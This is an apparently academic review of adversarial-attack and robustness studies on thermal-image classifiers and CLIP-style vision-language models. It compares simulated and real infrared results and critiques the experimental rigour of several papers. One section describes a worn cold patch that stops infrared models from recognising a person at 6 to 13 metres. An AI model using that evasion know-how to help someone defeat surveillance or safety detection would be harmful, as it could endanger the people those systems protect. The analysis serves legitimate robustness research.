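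A direct test would be to photograph the same cars with hot and cold engines, under the same light and from the same viewpoint, and compare each bonnet's simulated temperature with its measured one. A translator that uses only the photograph should fail this test, even if its other scores are high, because the car looks nearly the same in both photographs.

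## Do results on simulated infrared hold for real thermal cameras?

Results on simulated infrared images can hold for a real camera in two ways. The scores hold if a classifier that scores 80% on simulated images also scores about 80% on real ones. The ranking holds if the classifier that does better on simulated images also does better on real ones, even if the scores change. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to use needs the scores to hold, while a developer choosing between two networks needs only the ranking to hold.

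Checking either one requires testing the same models on both kinds of image, which researchers have seldom done.

### An early test on ship images

Edwards and Rawat (2020), in *Study of Adversarial Machine Learning with Infrared Examples for Surveillance Applications*, made simulated infrared images from the photographs in CIFAR-10, which are only 32 by 32 pixels. They converted the photographs to greyscale, adjusted the contrast, applied a Gaussian blur and kept a single channel. They then trained two networks on these images, a small eight-layer network trained from scratch and a ResNet pretrained on the colour originals. As a control, they used the same two designs on the unaltered photographs.

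The researchers measured each network's accuracy on clean test images and on images altered with projected gradient descent (PGD). They then retrained each network with altered images added to its training data, which they call adversarial training, and measured both accuracies again.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean, before | Attacked, before | Clean, after | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, simulated infrared | 49 | 11 | 60 | 46 |
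| Small network, photographs | 55 | 10 | 75 | 50 |
| ResNet, simulated infrared | 75.82 | 12.19 | 83.13 | 69.13 |
| ResNet, photographs | about 92 | 14.6 | 94.56 | 85.7 |

Both designs ended with lower accuracy on simulated infrared than on photographs. It is less clear whether the simulated images also made them easier to attack. After retraining, the small network kept 77% of its clean accuracy under attack on simulated infrared and 67% on photographs, while the ResNet kept 83% on simulated infrared and 91% on photographs.

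Edwards and Rawat then tested the two simulated-infrared networks on real LWIR images of ships from the VAIS dataset. They describe the effect of retraining as a gain in accuracy. The table compares this gain with the gain on simulated images.

| Gain from retraining (points) | Clean, simulated | Clean, real ships | Attacked, simulated | Attacked, real ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 11 | 11 | 35 | 40 |
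| ResNet | 7 | 6 | 57 | 58 |

The gains on real images are within 5 points of those on simulated ones. That is encouraging, but accuracy on the two could still differ, because a gain of 40 points could take a network from 5% to 45% or from 50% to 90%.

### How strong was the attack?

Edwards and Rawat do not state the perturbation budget ε or the number of attack steps, so nobody can repeat the test exactly or compare its robust accuracy with that of other studies.

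The networks' accuracy before retraining suggests that the attack was weak. They still classified 10% to 15% of the attacked images correctly, about as many as they would by guessing among ten classes. A white-box attacker can push accuracy below chance by using the gradient to move each image towards a wrong label. With the usual budget of 8/255, PGD typically reduces the accuracy of an unprotected CIFAR-10 network to nearly 0%.

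The other sign is the retrained ResNet's 85.7% accuracy on attacked photographs. Three years later, the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network in *OODRobustBench* had a similar clean accuracy but a robust accuracy of 70.8%. An ordinary ResNet from 2020 is very unlikely to have been 15 points more robust than a network at the top of that ranking. A smaller attack budget or fewer attack steps would explain the difference.

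The use of old adversarial examples would also explain the 85.7%. In Edwards and Rawat's pseudocode, the attack alters all the training images before retraining starts, whereas standard adversarial training renews the attack at every step. If the researchers also made the attacked test images before retraining, the 85.7% measures the retrained network's resistance to an attack made for the original network.

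In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a patch that fooled a version of CLIP on 94% of images. After they trained the model on patched images, the same patch succeeded only 15% of the time. But a patch redesigned for the retrained model succeeded 78% of the time, so testing with the old patch alone would have made the defence look far better than it was.

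### Did adversarial training raise clean accuracy?

Clean accuracy rose in all four of Edwards and Rawat's experiments, by up to 20 points for the small network on photographs. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, because it makes the network stop using features that are useful but easy to manipulate.

The gain may have come from extra training. The small networks started at 49% and 55% accuracy, which is low for CIFAR-10, so they probably had much left to learn. Retraining gave them more images and more passes through the data. A fair control would retrain the network for just as long on clean images only. Edwards and Rawat report that the small network began to overfit after 20 passes, so more training on the same images might not have helped. In that case, the altered images could have worked as ordinary data augmentation, which shows a network varied versions of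 its training images. Either way, the gain is weak evidence that resistance to attacks improves accuracy on clean infrared images.

### What can a test with only ships measure?

Every VAIS image shows a ship, and "ship" is one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Accuracy on VAIS is therefore probably the share of images that the network labels "ship", so a network that gives every image this label would score 100%.

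Suppose a hypothetical network labels 50% of ships and 5% of other objects as ships before retraining, and 61% and 20% afterwards. Its accuracy on VAIS rises by 11 points, the gain that Edwards and Rawat measured for the small network. But its average accuracy on ships and non-ships falls from 72.5% to 70.5%, because it mislabels more non-ships as ships. A test with several classes of real thermal object would reveal this, and so would a table of the labels the network gives to each type of object.

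This also affects the results under attack. If a network strongly associates smooth, empty backgrounds with ships, a small change to the image may not change the label. High accuracy under attack could then come from the sea and sky around the ship.

Edwards and Rawat also report VAIS results only for the networks trained on simulated infrared, not for those trained on ordinary photographs. Without both sets of results, we can't tell whether turning the images grey and blurring them improved performance on VAIS.

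Some of the findings hold despite these problems. Networks trained on grey, blurred photographs are vulnerable to gradient-based attacks, much like those trained on colour ones. Retraining on altered images helped against the attack used, both on simulated images and on real LWIR images of ships. The study does not establish how robust either network would be against a strong attack, or how well either would recognise objects other than ships through a thermal camera.

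### The same patch on simulated and real images

Hu, Dong and colleagues tested their attack on vision-language models using one simulated dataset and four real ones, which allows a better comparison. The simulated dataset, Infrared-COCO, has about 17,000 infrared images synthesised from COCO photographs. It comes from an earlier project to adapt language models to infrared images.

The researchers adapted four encoders from the CLIP family to infrared with Infrared-COCO. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The attack places a square patch on a person. The patch is a quarter of the person's height and contains a grid of curved black lines. A search adjusts the curves to move the image's embedding away from those of images of ordinary people. The attacker can see the embeddings but not the model's parameters or gradients.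 An attack succeeds if the encoder assigns the image to any of the 79 COCO classes other than "person".

For each encoder, Hu and colleagues made one patch using Infrared-COCO and pasted it unchanged into images from LSOTB-TIR (a thermal tracking dataset), LLVIP, M3FD and FLIR. They also made new patches for each of these datasets. The table gives unweighted averages over the four real datasets.

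| Attack success rate (%) | Infrared-COCO | Same patch, real images | Range over the four datasets | New patches, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 94.3 | 98.0 | 93–100 | 99.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 61.7 | 21.7 | 15–26 | 36.6 |
| EVA-CLIP | 48.3 | 31.7 | 12–51 | 57.3 |
| Meta-CLIP | 34.3 | 34.3 | 12–47 | 49.8 |

The success rate against OpenAI's CLIP held on real images, but the rate against OpenCLIP fell by 40 points. Meta-CLIP's average on real images is the same as its score on Infrared-COCO, but the individual results range from 12% to 47%. No single correction would convert the simulated scores into the real ones.

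The encoders' ranking also changed. OpenCLIP was the second-easiest to fool on Infrared-COCO but the hardest on the real images, with both reused and new patches. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are the same, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Between the simulated and real results, it is 0.2 for the reused patches and 0.4 for the new ones. With only four encoders, a random order has a 9 in 24 chance of reaching 0.4 or more, so these results provide little evidence that the simulated ranking is useful.

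Part of the change may come from the search for patches rather than the images. Against Meta-CLIP, a patch made for LSOTB-TIR succeeded on 70.2% of the Infrared-COCO images, twice as often as the patch made for Infrared-COCO. The search had missed a much better patch, so Meta-CLIP only looked like the most robust encoder. Using the best patch found for each encoder and dataset still gives a rank correlation of 0.4, and OpenCLIP is again the hardest to fool on real images.

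The FLIR results also look fragile because they may rest on a few dozen images at most. The reused patches succeeded on 14.81%, 12.12% and 11.76% of the FLIR images for three of the encoders. No whole number of successes out of 300 images, the number in the main test, gives these percentages, but 4 out of 27, 4 out of 33 and 2 out of 17 do. OpenCLIP still ranks last without FLIR.

A high success rate on real images can also be partly due to the model's poor recognition of those images. The encoders were trained on infrared images from Infrared-COCO, so the real datasets were unfamiliar to them. If an encoder hardly recognises a person before the attack, almost any patch will change the label. For the main test, Hu and colleagues kept only images that the model labelled "person" with a probability above 50%. Reporting the success rate of a plain grey patch on the same real images would show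 how much of the effect depends on the patch's design.

The comparison covers only people. On Infrared-COCO, patches made for other classes succeeded on 99% of dogs, 61% of cars and 56% of bicycles. The patch for people also lowered the scores of captions and answers from six larger vision-language models by 15 to 23 points out of 100. Those tests used only Infrared-COCO, so it is unknown whether the effects would be similar on real thermal images.

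### From a pasted patch to a worn one

Pasting a patch into a real thermal image still only simulates the attack. Hu and colleagues also tested a physical patch, made of cold material at 24 °C, which they attached to an inner garment and covered with an outer one. They filmed the wearer with an infrared camera at 6 to 13 metres, and the attack succeeded in 70.8% of frames indoors and 74.0% outdoors.

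Compared with the digital rate of 94.3%, this looks like a loss of 20 to 24 points between simulation and reality. For OpenAI's CLIP, the default model, the table suggests that most of the loss comes from making and wearing the patch, because a pasted patch succeeded at least as often on real images as on simulated ones. This assumes that the people and scenes in the videos were about as easy to attack as those in the datasets.

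The lines of the pasted patch are black, the lowest grey level. A real patch made with cloth and cold packs, at 24 °C, appears black only if nothing else in view is much colder. On a street at 10 °C, it would be brighter than the pavement. Clothing also spreads the heat, which blurs the lines.

The lines are also thin. On a person 1.7 metres tall, the patch would be about 43 cm wide and its lines about 1.7 cm thick. The camera's image is 384 pixels wide. If we assume a 50-degree lens for illustration, each pixel would cover 2.4 cm at 10 metres, so the lines would be narrower than a pixel.

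The worn patch therefore did surprisingly well. In the digital tests, replacing the curved lines with straight ones cut the success rate from 94% to 7%, which suggests that the exact shape matters a lot. If the camera blurred most of that shape, the broad cold area may explain much of the worn patch's success. Filming the same person with a plain cold patch, and with no patch, would test this. The number of frames also makes the result look more certain than it is. Each scene supplied roughly 240 to 270 frames (80 to 90 seconds of video at three frames per second), but neighbouring frames of one person are nearly identical.

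Results from other attacks do not suggest that effectiveness drops by a consistent amount between digital and physical tests. The cold patches in *Thermal Topology Collapse* worked better when worn than in simulation, but Cohen and Sharif's printed glasses worked much worse than their digital versions against models they were not designed for.

### Are AirflowAttack's images really infrared?

*AirflowAttack* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) attacks vision-language models that interpret aerial and satellite images. It adds one fixed pattern, which resembles ripples of warm air, to every image. The pattern can change each pixel by up to 100 grey levels, whereas the usual limit is eight. In a thermal scene with a range of 20 K, 100 levels would correspond to almost 8 K, although the average change in the paper's example is only 3.4 levels.

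Whether that conversion applies depends on where the images came from. The researchers took them from five collections of captioned remote-sensing images, which are mostly ordinary colour images. They kept an image if its filename or metadata marked it as infrared and nothing marked it as RGB. Of the 10,000 test images, 8,138 came from the RS5M collection.

The word "infrared" in a filename is weak evidence that a thermal sensor took the picture. In remote sensing, it often means near-infrared, which records reflected sunlight. It can also describe a greyscale or artificially coloured picture. Su and colleagues call the retained pictures "infrared-style".

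Other details suggest that the images are not LWIR. The scene classes in their examples include "white roofs", "white road" and "grey river", but a thermal camera does not record whether a roof is white. These names may have come from captions written for colour pictures. The images also show aeroplanes and tennis courts. The thermal sensors on the Landsat satellites have pixels about 100 metres wide, too coarse to show a tennis court 24 metres long. Thermal cameras on aircraft can show such detail, but thousands of their images scattered through general-purpose collections would be unusual. None of this proves that the pictures are altered photographs. Comparing each file with its original record, including the sensor and wavelength, would settle the question.

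The attack changed the predicted scene for 48.5% of images on average across five CLIP models, compared with 27.7% to 37.0% for four simpler disturbances, such as stripes and sensor drift. Su and colleagues count any changed prediction as a success, including a change from one wrong label to another. This can greatly affect the success rate when a model is often wrong to begin with. The six larger models they tested named the correct scene for only 21% to 35% of the unaltered images.

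AirflowAttack mostly loses its advantage over simpler disturbances on those larger models. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 35.2% to 21.8% under AirflowAttack and to between 20.9% and 22.0% under the other disturbances. AirflowAttack caused the largest drop in scene accuracy for only three of the six models.

Su and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-VL's score for describing infrared cues rose under attack, from 86.6% to 94.4%. They think the model mistook the pattern for real heat. But the score rose to about 94% under every other disturbance too, including stripes, which look nothing like warm air. The model was also asked to mention features such as "high contrast" and "bright structures", which an ordinary greyscale photograph has too. So the result is poor evidence that the model was reasoning about temperature.

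All the tests were digital. AirflowAttack shows that a strong, smooth pattern can change how these models label grey aerial pictures. It does not provide a success rate for LWIR images.

### Two attacks with QR-like patterns

Two further attacks use patterns that resemble QR codes. In *InfraQR*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) put a black-and-white patch covering less than 3% of the image at its edge, away from the main object. They had full access to each encoder and optimised a separate patch for every image. OpenAI CLIP's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 0.7%, while EVA-CLIP's fell only from 98.3% to 62.4%.

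Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QR-Structured Thermal Triggers for Targeted Semantic Attacks on Infrared Vision-Language Models*, tried the harder task of making the model choose a particular wrong label. Their fainter pattern has "cold", "neutral" and "hot" squares, and the attacker needs only the model's outputs. The attack succeeded 34.3% of the time on average, compared with 13.9% for the best of the three older patterns they adapted.

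Both studies tested 30 classes with ten images each. Li and colleagues took theirs from Infrared-Image-Instruct-12K and did not state whether a thermal camera had recorded the images. It is plausible that the images were simulated, since real road datasets such as FLIR have far fewer kinds of object. Accuracy before the attack was 96% to 99%, so this set is much easier than the real thermal crops on which unadapted CLIP averaged 52%. It is easier partly because the researchers used a vision-language model to find the images that best matched each class and then checked them by hand.

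"Hot" and "cold" in Chen and colleagues' attack are changes in grey level, not measured temperatures, so the test leaves out the spread of heat and the camera's automatic gain control. Li and colleagues do not claim that their patch would still work after printing, with sensor noise or from a different viewpoint.

In all three studies, including the one that used Infrared-COCO, OpenAI's CLIP was the easiest encoder to fool and OpenCLIP the second easiest, although the encoders differed by only a few points in Chen and colleagues' test. On the four real datasets, OpenCLIP was the hardest to fool. If the images in the two QR studies are also simulated, agreement between simulated tests would be a poor guide to results on real images. The studies share several authors and probably much of their method, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

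### How to validate a simulated dataset

The best starting point is a set of labelled image pairs in which a visible camera and a thermal camera recorded the same scene. The tester simulates an infrared image from each visible photograph, then compares the classifier's results on the simulated and real thermal images. Both test sets contain the same objects in the same positions with the same labels, so a gap in results cannot be due to one set having harder scenes. If a learned translator makes the simulated images, it must not have been trained on these pairs or on neighbouring frames from the same videos.

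The tester then scores the same models on both sets, using the same prompts and image preparation. An invented example with five models shows how to compare the results.

| Model | Simulated accuracy (%) | Real accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Simulated rank | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 52 | 28 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 74 | 55 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 69 | 41 | 28 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 66 | 47 | 19 | 4 | 3 |
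| E | 60 | 30 | 30 | 5 | 5 |

Accuracy on simulated infrared differs from accuracy on real thermal images by 24.8 points on average, so simulated scores are a poor guide to the level of accuracy on real cameras. Model A fails on one simulated image in five but on almost half of the real ones.

Subtracting the mean gap of 24.8 points from every simulated score would bring each prediction to within 6 points of the real accuracy, but that mean comes from the same five models. A fairer check is to calculate the mean gap from four models and use it to predict the real accuracy of the fifth. For model E, the other four have a mean gap of 23.5 points, so the predicted accuracy is 36.5%, which is 6.5 points too high.

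Spearman's rank correlation compares the order:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Four of the models differ by one rank and the fifth does not differ, so Σd² = 4 and

ρ = 1 − (6 · 4) / (5 · 24) = 0.8

The simulated images are therefore much more useful for ranking these models than for predicting their accuracy. Model A leads on simulated images but is 3 points less accurate than B on real ones. In this example, every lead of 8 points or more on simulated images also holds on real ones, but a 6-point lead does not always hold.

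A correlation of 0.8 from only five models is limited evidence that the two rankings agree. Unrelated rankings would have about a 7% chance of correlating at 0.8 or more (8 of the 120 possible orders). Testing 15 or 20 models would be much more informative. They should include several of similar quality, because any reasonable test can separate a very good model from a very bad one, which raises the correlation without helping a developer choose between the best candidates.

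The 3-point difference between A and B could also be chance, because with 400 real images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The tester can estimate the uncertainty in the ranks by repeatedly resampling the images with replacement and recalculating the ranks. Each resample should draw whole videos rather than single frames, because neighbouring frames are not independent.

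The original photographs and plain greyscale versions of them should go through the same comparison. If they predict the ranking of classifiers on real thermal images as well as the simulated infrared does, the simulation adds nothing to the test. Results for each class are also useful, since a good average can hide the fact that a simulator works for people but fails for vehicles.

Robust accuracy needs its own validation, because a simulated set can give the right clean accuracy but still misestimate robust accuracy. In the earlier bell-curve example, a simulator that gave its images twice the contrast of the real camera would pass the test on clean images but overstate robust accuracy by 34 points. The tester should run a new attack on each model and each set of images, and state the attack's budget, the number of steps, and whether the three copied channels must stay equal.

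## Which training methods help on thermal images, and what do they cost?

The choice of training method depends mostly on which thermal data a developer can get. Labelled thermal images are the scarcest. Pairs of visible and thermal images are easier to collect, because two cameras mounted side by side can record them and nobody has to label the objects. Other models can caption the pairs, and translation networks can turn labelled photographs into simulated thermal images.

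Most methods that use these sources aim for higher accuracy on clean thermal images, and their developers report no tests under attack. Knowledge-guided adversarial training defends against attacks, but it needs labelled thermal images, and its developers tested it only on detectors.

### Pairs of visible and thermal images

The simplest way to use paired photographs and thermal images is distillation. A fixed "teacher" network receives the photograph, and a "student" network learns to give the matching thermal image a similar embedding. Training requires no labels, and the trained student needs only the thermal image. AnyThermal, by Maheshwari and colleagues, trains a thermal copy of the image encoder DINOv2 this way.

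The student can learn only what the teacher finds in the photograph. If a pedestrian on an unlit street is invisible in the photograph but bright in the thermal image, the training rewards the student for ignoring the pedestrian. Requiring the student to match the teacher exactly can also remove heat information that no photograph contains.

TMT, the method that Wang and colleagues developed to adapt CLIP, tries to avoid the second problem. It starts from two general descriptions. One describes visible images, with reflected light, rich colour and fine texture. The other describes infrared images, with emitted heat, little colour and smoother texture. CLIP's text encoder turns them into embeddings e_vis and e_IR, and their difference gives a direction of length 1:

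d = (e_vis − e_IR) / ‖e_vis − e_IR‖

During training, TMT adds a fixed multiple of d to the embedding v of each thermal image:

v′ = v + α · d, with α = 0.3

The shifted embedding v′ stands in for the embedding of a photograph. The first loss compares it with u, the embedding that the original CLIP gives the matching photograph:

semantic loss = 1 − cos(v′, u)

The second loss comes from a fixed diffusion model that generates photographs from CLIP embeddings. The model receives v′ and a compressed version of the real photograph, and the loss compares its output g with random noise ε. Normally the developer would first add that noise to the photograph, so that the model could estimate it. Wang and colleagues leave it out because adding it made training collapse. The model therefore has no way to predict ε, and the average loss simplifies to

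average of ‖g − ε‖² = ‖g‖² + a constant

The second loss therefore only pushes the model's output towards zero. This could still be useful, because a clean photograph contains no noise to remove, and the output may be closer to zero when the embedding fits the photograph.

The ablation tests each part by leaving it out.

| Version of CLIP | Accuracy, four source-disjoint datasets (%) | Accuracy, all eight datasets (%) | Segmentation, mIoU (%) |
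|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 42.48 | 52.33 | 15.61 |
| Shift and semantic loss | 48.23 | 59.78 | 17.69 |
| Shift and diffusion loss | 44.55 | 54.98 | 16.73 |
| Both losses, no shift | 46.18 | 55.79 | 16.27 |
| Full TMT | 48.92 | 60.40 | 17.81 |

The shift and the semantic loss together account for 5.75 of the 6.44 points gained on the source-disjoint datasets, and the diffusion loss adds the other 0.69. That small gain could be due to chance, because varying α between 0.1 and 0.4 changes accuracy by 1.3 points, and Wang and colleagues chose 0.3 from results on the same benchmarks.

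The content of the text matters more. Random directions gave 46.06%, about the same as no shift. Text that only named the two kinds of image gave 46.57%. Reversing the direction gave 40.22%, less than unadapted CLIP.

The shift helps even though TMT applies it only during training. Because v + α · d has to match the photograph's embedding, v itself ends up displaced towards the infrared description. The prompts in the accuracy tests also describe how objects look in infrared, so they may lie in the same direction. If that is why the shift works, it may help less with neutral prompts such as "a car".

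Training used about 70,000 pairs and took 1,000 steps on eight RTX 4090 graphics cards. The adapted model takes no more compute to run than CLIP. Wang and colleagues did not test it under corruptions or attacks. After training with the diffusion loss alone, a linear probe on the embeddings explained only 7% of the variation in brightness, compared with 26% for CLIP. An encoder less sensitive to overall brightness might be more robust when the camera's gain control changes the image, but this would need a direct test.

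### Generated captions

Qazi and colleagues train T-CLIP on captions that a vision-language model generates from the visible-light photograph of each scene. They train a separate set of LoRA matrices in CLIP's image and text encoders for each of two levels of caption detail, then combine the two sets when matching images with text. On KAIST, this raised Recall@1 from 0.3% to about 8%.

Part of that gain may come from T-CLIP learning the caption-writing model's phrasing, because the test captions are also synthetic. The captions' descriptions of which objects are warm are guesses, so T-CLIP can learn to associate cars with the phrase "hot engine" without learning to recognise a hot engine.

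Wang and colleagues compared training on captions with training on image pairs, though they did not test T-CLIP. They fine-tuned one copy of CLIP on captioned infrared images from IR-TD. They fine-tuned another on the same pairs of thermal images and photographs as TMT, matching each thermal image's embedding directly to that of its photograph.

| Training | Accuracy, four datasets (%) | Accuracy, all eight (%) | Correct caption ranked first, IR-TD (%) |
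|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 42.48 | 52.33 | 5.00 |
| Pairs, direct matching | 43.52 | 51.11 | 4.39 |
| Pairs, TMT | 48.92 | 60.40 | 6.72 |
| Captions from IR-TD | 46.15 | 53.28 | 18.12 |

Training on captions worked much better for finding the right text, while TMT worked better for classification. The caption-trained model had an advantage in both tests. Its training captions come from the same collection as the retrieval test captions, and its training data, IR-TD, includes images from JU-VNT-T, one of the four classification datasets. Without JU-VNT-T, its classification average is 44.3%, compared with 48.5% for TMT.

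Direct matching slightly lowered the average over all eight datasets, so having pairs is not enough to improve a classifier. Whether they help can depend on how the training uses them.

### Simulated thermal images

In *Thermal-Det*, Ranasinghe, Schenck and colleagues (2026) used no labelled thermal images to train an "open-vocabulary" detector, which searches for whatever objects a text prompt names. They turned more than a million photographs into simulated thermal images with F-ViTA, kept the original bounding boxes and removed words about colour and lighting from the captions.

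The detector started as a copy of Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector trained on photographs. It learned from the simulated images and, through distillation, from about 250,000 real pairs. In distillation, the original Grounding DINO found objects in each photograph, and three losses trained the thermal copy to match the original's boxes, features and confidence. A language model also learned to describe the images from the detector's features, which gave the detector a further training signal. The language model is not needed after training.

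Another component combines each class name with learned descriptors meant to capture properties such as "hot" or "reflective". It then compares the object with every version of the name and keeps the best match. Removing it lowered AP on FLIR-Aligned by 0.8 points.

The table shows AP, averaged over IoU thresholds, on seven real thermal datasets. The second column gives the best result among the detectors trained only on photographs. The last column gives the scores that the supplement to *Thermal-Det* reports for Grounding DINO after fine-tuning on labelled thermal images.

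| AP (%) | Grounding DINO | Best photograph-trained detector | Thermal-Det | Grounding DINO, fine-tuned with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR-Aligned | 33.7 | 35.9 | 37.2 | 41.4 |
| FLIR-V2 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 20.0 |
| CAMEL | 48.2 | 48.2 | 51.1 | 47.8 |
| Utokyo | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 12.9 |
| SMOD | 13.5 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 27.4 |
| MFAD | 9.3 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 19.4 |
| LLVIP | 52.2 | 56.1 | 56.6 | 70.6 |

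Thermal-Det outperforms the photograph-trained detectors on six datasets, but LLMDet is slightly ahead on MFAD. The abstract claims consistent gains of 2 to 4 points, but the difference from the best photograph-trained detector ranges from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 2.9. Fine-tuning with labels beat Thermal-Det by 4 to 14 points on every dataset except CAMEL, where it slightly reduced performance.

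Thermal-Det still detects many classes poorly. On FLIR-V2, its AP was 36.6% for people and 35% for cars, but only 0.6% for motorcycles and traffic lights. Ranasinghe and colleagues attribute these failures to small objects and weak thermal contrast.

It is unclear how much the real pairs contribute. In the ablation, distillation added 2.1 points on FLIR-Aligned. But in the supplement, a detector trained only on simulated images scored 37.2% there, the same as the full Thermal-Det. Unadapted Grounding DINO scored 20.0% on this dataset in the ablation, not 33.7%, so the two experiments must have used different test conditions. A developer with no pairs could reasonably try the simulated images alone first.

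In the supplement, Ranasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated images do not fully reproduce emissivity, temperature gradients or sensor noise, and that the teacher's mistakes can pass to the thermal detector. They report an FID of 41.4 between the simulated images and FLIR-Aligned, close to the 38.7 between two real FLIR datasets. As with other translators, a low FID doesn't mean that the right objects appear hot in the simulated images. Ranasinghe and colleagues did not test Thermal-Det under attack.

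### Unpaired images and domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is an older approach for developers who have labelled photographs and unlabelled thermal images, but no pairs showing the same scene. Akkaya, Altinel and Halici (2021) combined two versions of it in *Self-training Guided Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Thermal Imagery*.

The first version trains a second network, called a domain discriminator, to tell from an image's features whether it is a photograph or a thermal image. The classifier's feature extractor learns to make this difficult. A common form of the objective is

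loss for the feature extractor = classification loss on photographs − λ · discriminator's loss

If the discriminator can no longer distinguish photographs from thermal images, a classifier trained on the photographs' features is more likely to work on thermal images. The method is called "adversarial" because the two networks are trained with opposing objectives. It does not train on images altered to cause mistakes, so there is no reason to expect it to protect against PGD.

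Matching features overall can also match the wrong classes. If half of the photographs show people but only a tenth of the thermal images do, matching pushes the features of some cars in thermal images towards those of people. The second version, self-training, can counteract this. The classifier labels the thermal images itself, and training continues on the labels that seem reliable. But confident mistakes also become training data, so self-training can reinforce errors such as labelling warm, empty parking bays as cars.

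TMT's evaluation does not include this method, so there is no fair comparison between the two.

### Adversarial training with thermal knowledge

Adversarial training was developed mainly for visible-light images, but it can also be used on infrared ones. In *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on real infrared images and added information about which classes usually appear brighter. Their method, KGAT, is based on the assumption that grey levels change with the weather and the camera, but the brightness order of some classes stays mostly the same. For example, people might usually be brighter than cars.

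Before training, the software uses the labelled boxes to calculate the average grey level of each class in every image, then ranks the classes and the background by brightness. It also measures how stable each relation is across the dataset:

stability = | images where A is brighter − images where B is brighter | / images with both

If people are brighter than cars in 90 of 100 images, the stability of that pair is 0.8. If each is brighter in half of the images, the stability is 0. The score S of an image is the average stability of the pairs of classes in it.

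During training, PGD alters each image and the detector draws boxes on the result. The software calculates the average grey level inside the predicted boxes and compares the predicted order with the true one, using Spearman's rank correlation ρ. A "car" box that has landed on cold road, for instance, can put cars in the wrong place in the order. Two weights then determine how much the image counts:

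w₁ = 1 − ln(1 + 0.5 · ρ)
w₂ = (0.95 + 0.1 · S)^1.1
loss = average of ( w₁ · w₂ · detection loss )

An image with a perfectly predicted order (ρ = 1) has a w₁ of 0.59, and one with a completely reversed order (ρ = −1) has 1.69. The second image therefore counts almost three times as much in training, other things being equal. Training treats both weights as constants, so it gives more weight to images where the predicted order is wrong but never directly penalises the wrong order.

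KGAT is used on top of other adversarial training methods. The table shows AP50 for the detector YOLOv8 with ordinary training, with SALC (an earlier adversarial training method that also modifies the network), and with SALC plus KGAT. The attack is ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, and it alternates between disturbing the labels and the boxes. The last column averages the scores under blur, salt noise and Gaussian noise.

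| AP50 (%) | Clean | Attacked | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3FD, ordinary training | 81.6 | 11.8 | 57.3 |
| M3FD, SALC | 71.2 | 61.3 | 50.1 |
| M3FD, SALC and KGAT | 73.9 | 69.9 | 59.4 |
| FLIR, ordinary training | 68.7 | 7.9 | 47.4 |
| FLIR, SALC | 59.2 | 45.2 | 45.0 |
| FLIR, SALC and KGAT | 63.6 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| KAIST, ordinary training | 74.9 | 7.2 | 51.4 |
| KAIST, SALC | 62.0 | 50.5 | 48.4 |
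| KAIST, SALC and KGAT | 67.2 | 56.6 | 57.0 |

KGAT improved SALC in every column. Zhao and colleagues' claim that it raises clean accuracy is true only in comparison with other adversarial training. Compared with ordinary training, KGAT lowered YOLOv8's accuracy on clean images by 5 to 8 points. The older detector SSD did not lose clean accuracy when they combined KGAT with RobustDet, which adapts the network's filters to each image.

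KGAT took 4% longer to train than SALC alone, about nine hours in total for M3FD, and doesn't slow the finished detector.

### Is the thermal knowledge responsible?

The gains could come from giving more weight to difficult images, whatever makes them difficult. Zhao and colleagues argue that KGAT helps more when a dataset has more classes, because there are more relations to learn. Their results do not clearly support this. KGAT raised YOLOv8's average score across all tests by 8.3 points on M3FD, which has six classes, by 7.9 on KAIST, which labels essentially only pedestrians, and by 6.3 on FLIR, which has 15 classes.

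In the ablation on M3FD, adding the stability weight w₂ to w₁ raised YOLOv8's clean score from 72.0% to 73.9% and its attacked score from 68.1% to 69.9%. These gains are surprising because w₂ varies only between 0.945 and 1.055, so the most stable image counts at most 12% more than the least stable one. Repeated training runs would show whether such a small adjustment causes the gains.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues shifted and resized the training boxes at random. This should make the measured grey levels less accurate, but KGAT's lead over SALC under attack grew from 8 points with the smallest box errors to 10 with the largest. The order of the classes by grey level may stay the same even when the boxes are inaccurate, so this result doesn't rule out that thermal knowledge helps.

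KGAT beat CWAT, another adversarial training method that uses weights. But CWAT weights classes instead of images, so the comparison doesn't show whether the thermal order itself helps. A better control would weight each image by how poorly its boxes fit, without using grey levels. If that worked as well as KGAT, the thermal order would be unnecessary.

### How demanding were the attacks?

KGAT doesn't require a specially adapted attack, unlike defences that filter the image or hide the gradient. Its knowledge affects only the training weights, and the finished detector never checks the order of the classes. An attacker can therefore use the detector's gradient as usual, without having to preserve or reverse that order.

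The attacks may still have been too weak. YOLOv8 trained with SALC and KGAT lost only 4 points on M3FD under the ten-step attack, while SSD trained the same way lost 31. DAG, another attack, ran for 150 steps but lowered YOLOv8's score by less than 3 points. YOLOv8 could be that much more robust, or the attacks might be poorly suited to it. Tests with many more PGD steps and several random starts would help show which explanation is right.

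Zhao and colleagues also used scores under the ten-step attack to help choose which saved version of each detector to evaluate. If they computed those scores on the test images, the reported scores under attack are somewhat too high.

KGAT was much less effective against infrared patches. On FLIR images of people the detector had found before the attack, patches succeeded 65.6% of the time against KGAT and 71.4% against SALC alone. KGAT may therefore help against someone who makes small edits to image files, but it offers little protection against someone wearing a patch.

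### What if the thermal contrast reverses?

KGAT takes the correct brightness order from each training image, so cars may be brighter than people in an image from a hot afternoon. Zhao and colleagues also found some improvement on images with unstable relations, though less than on images with stable ones.

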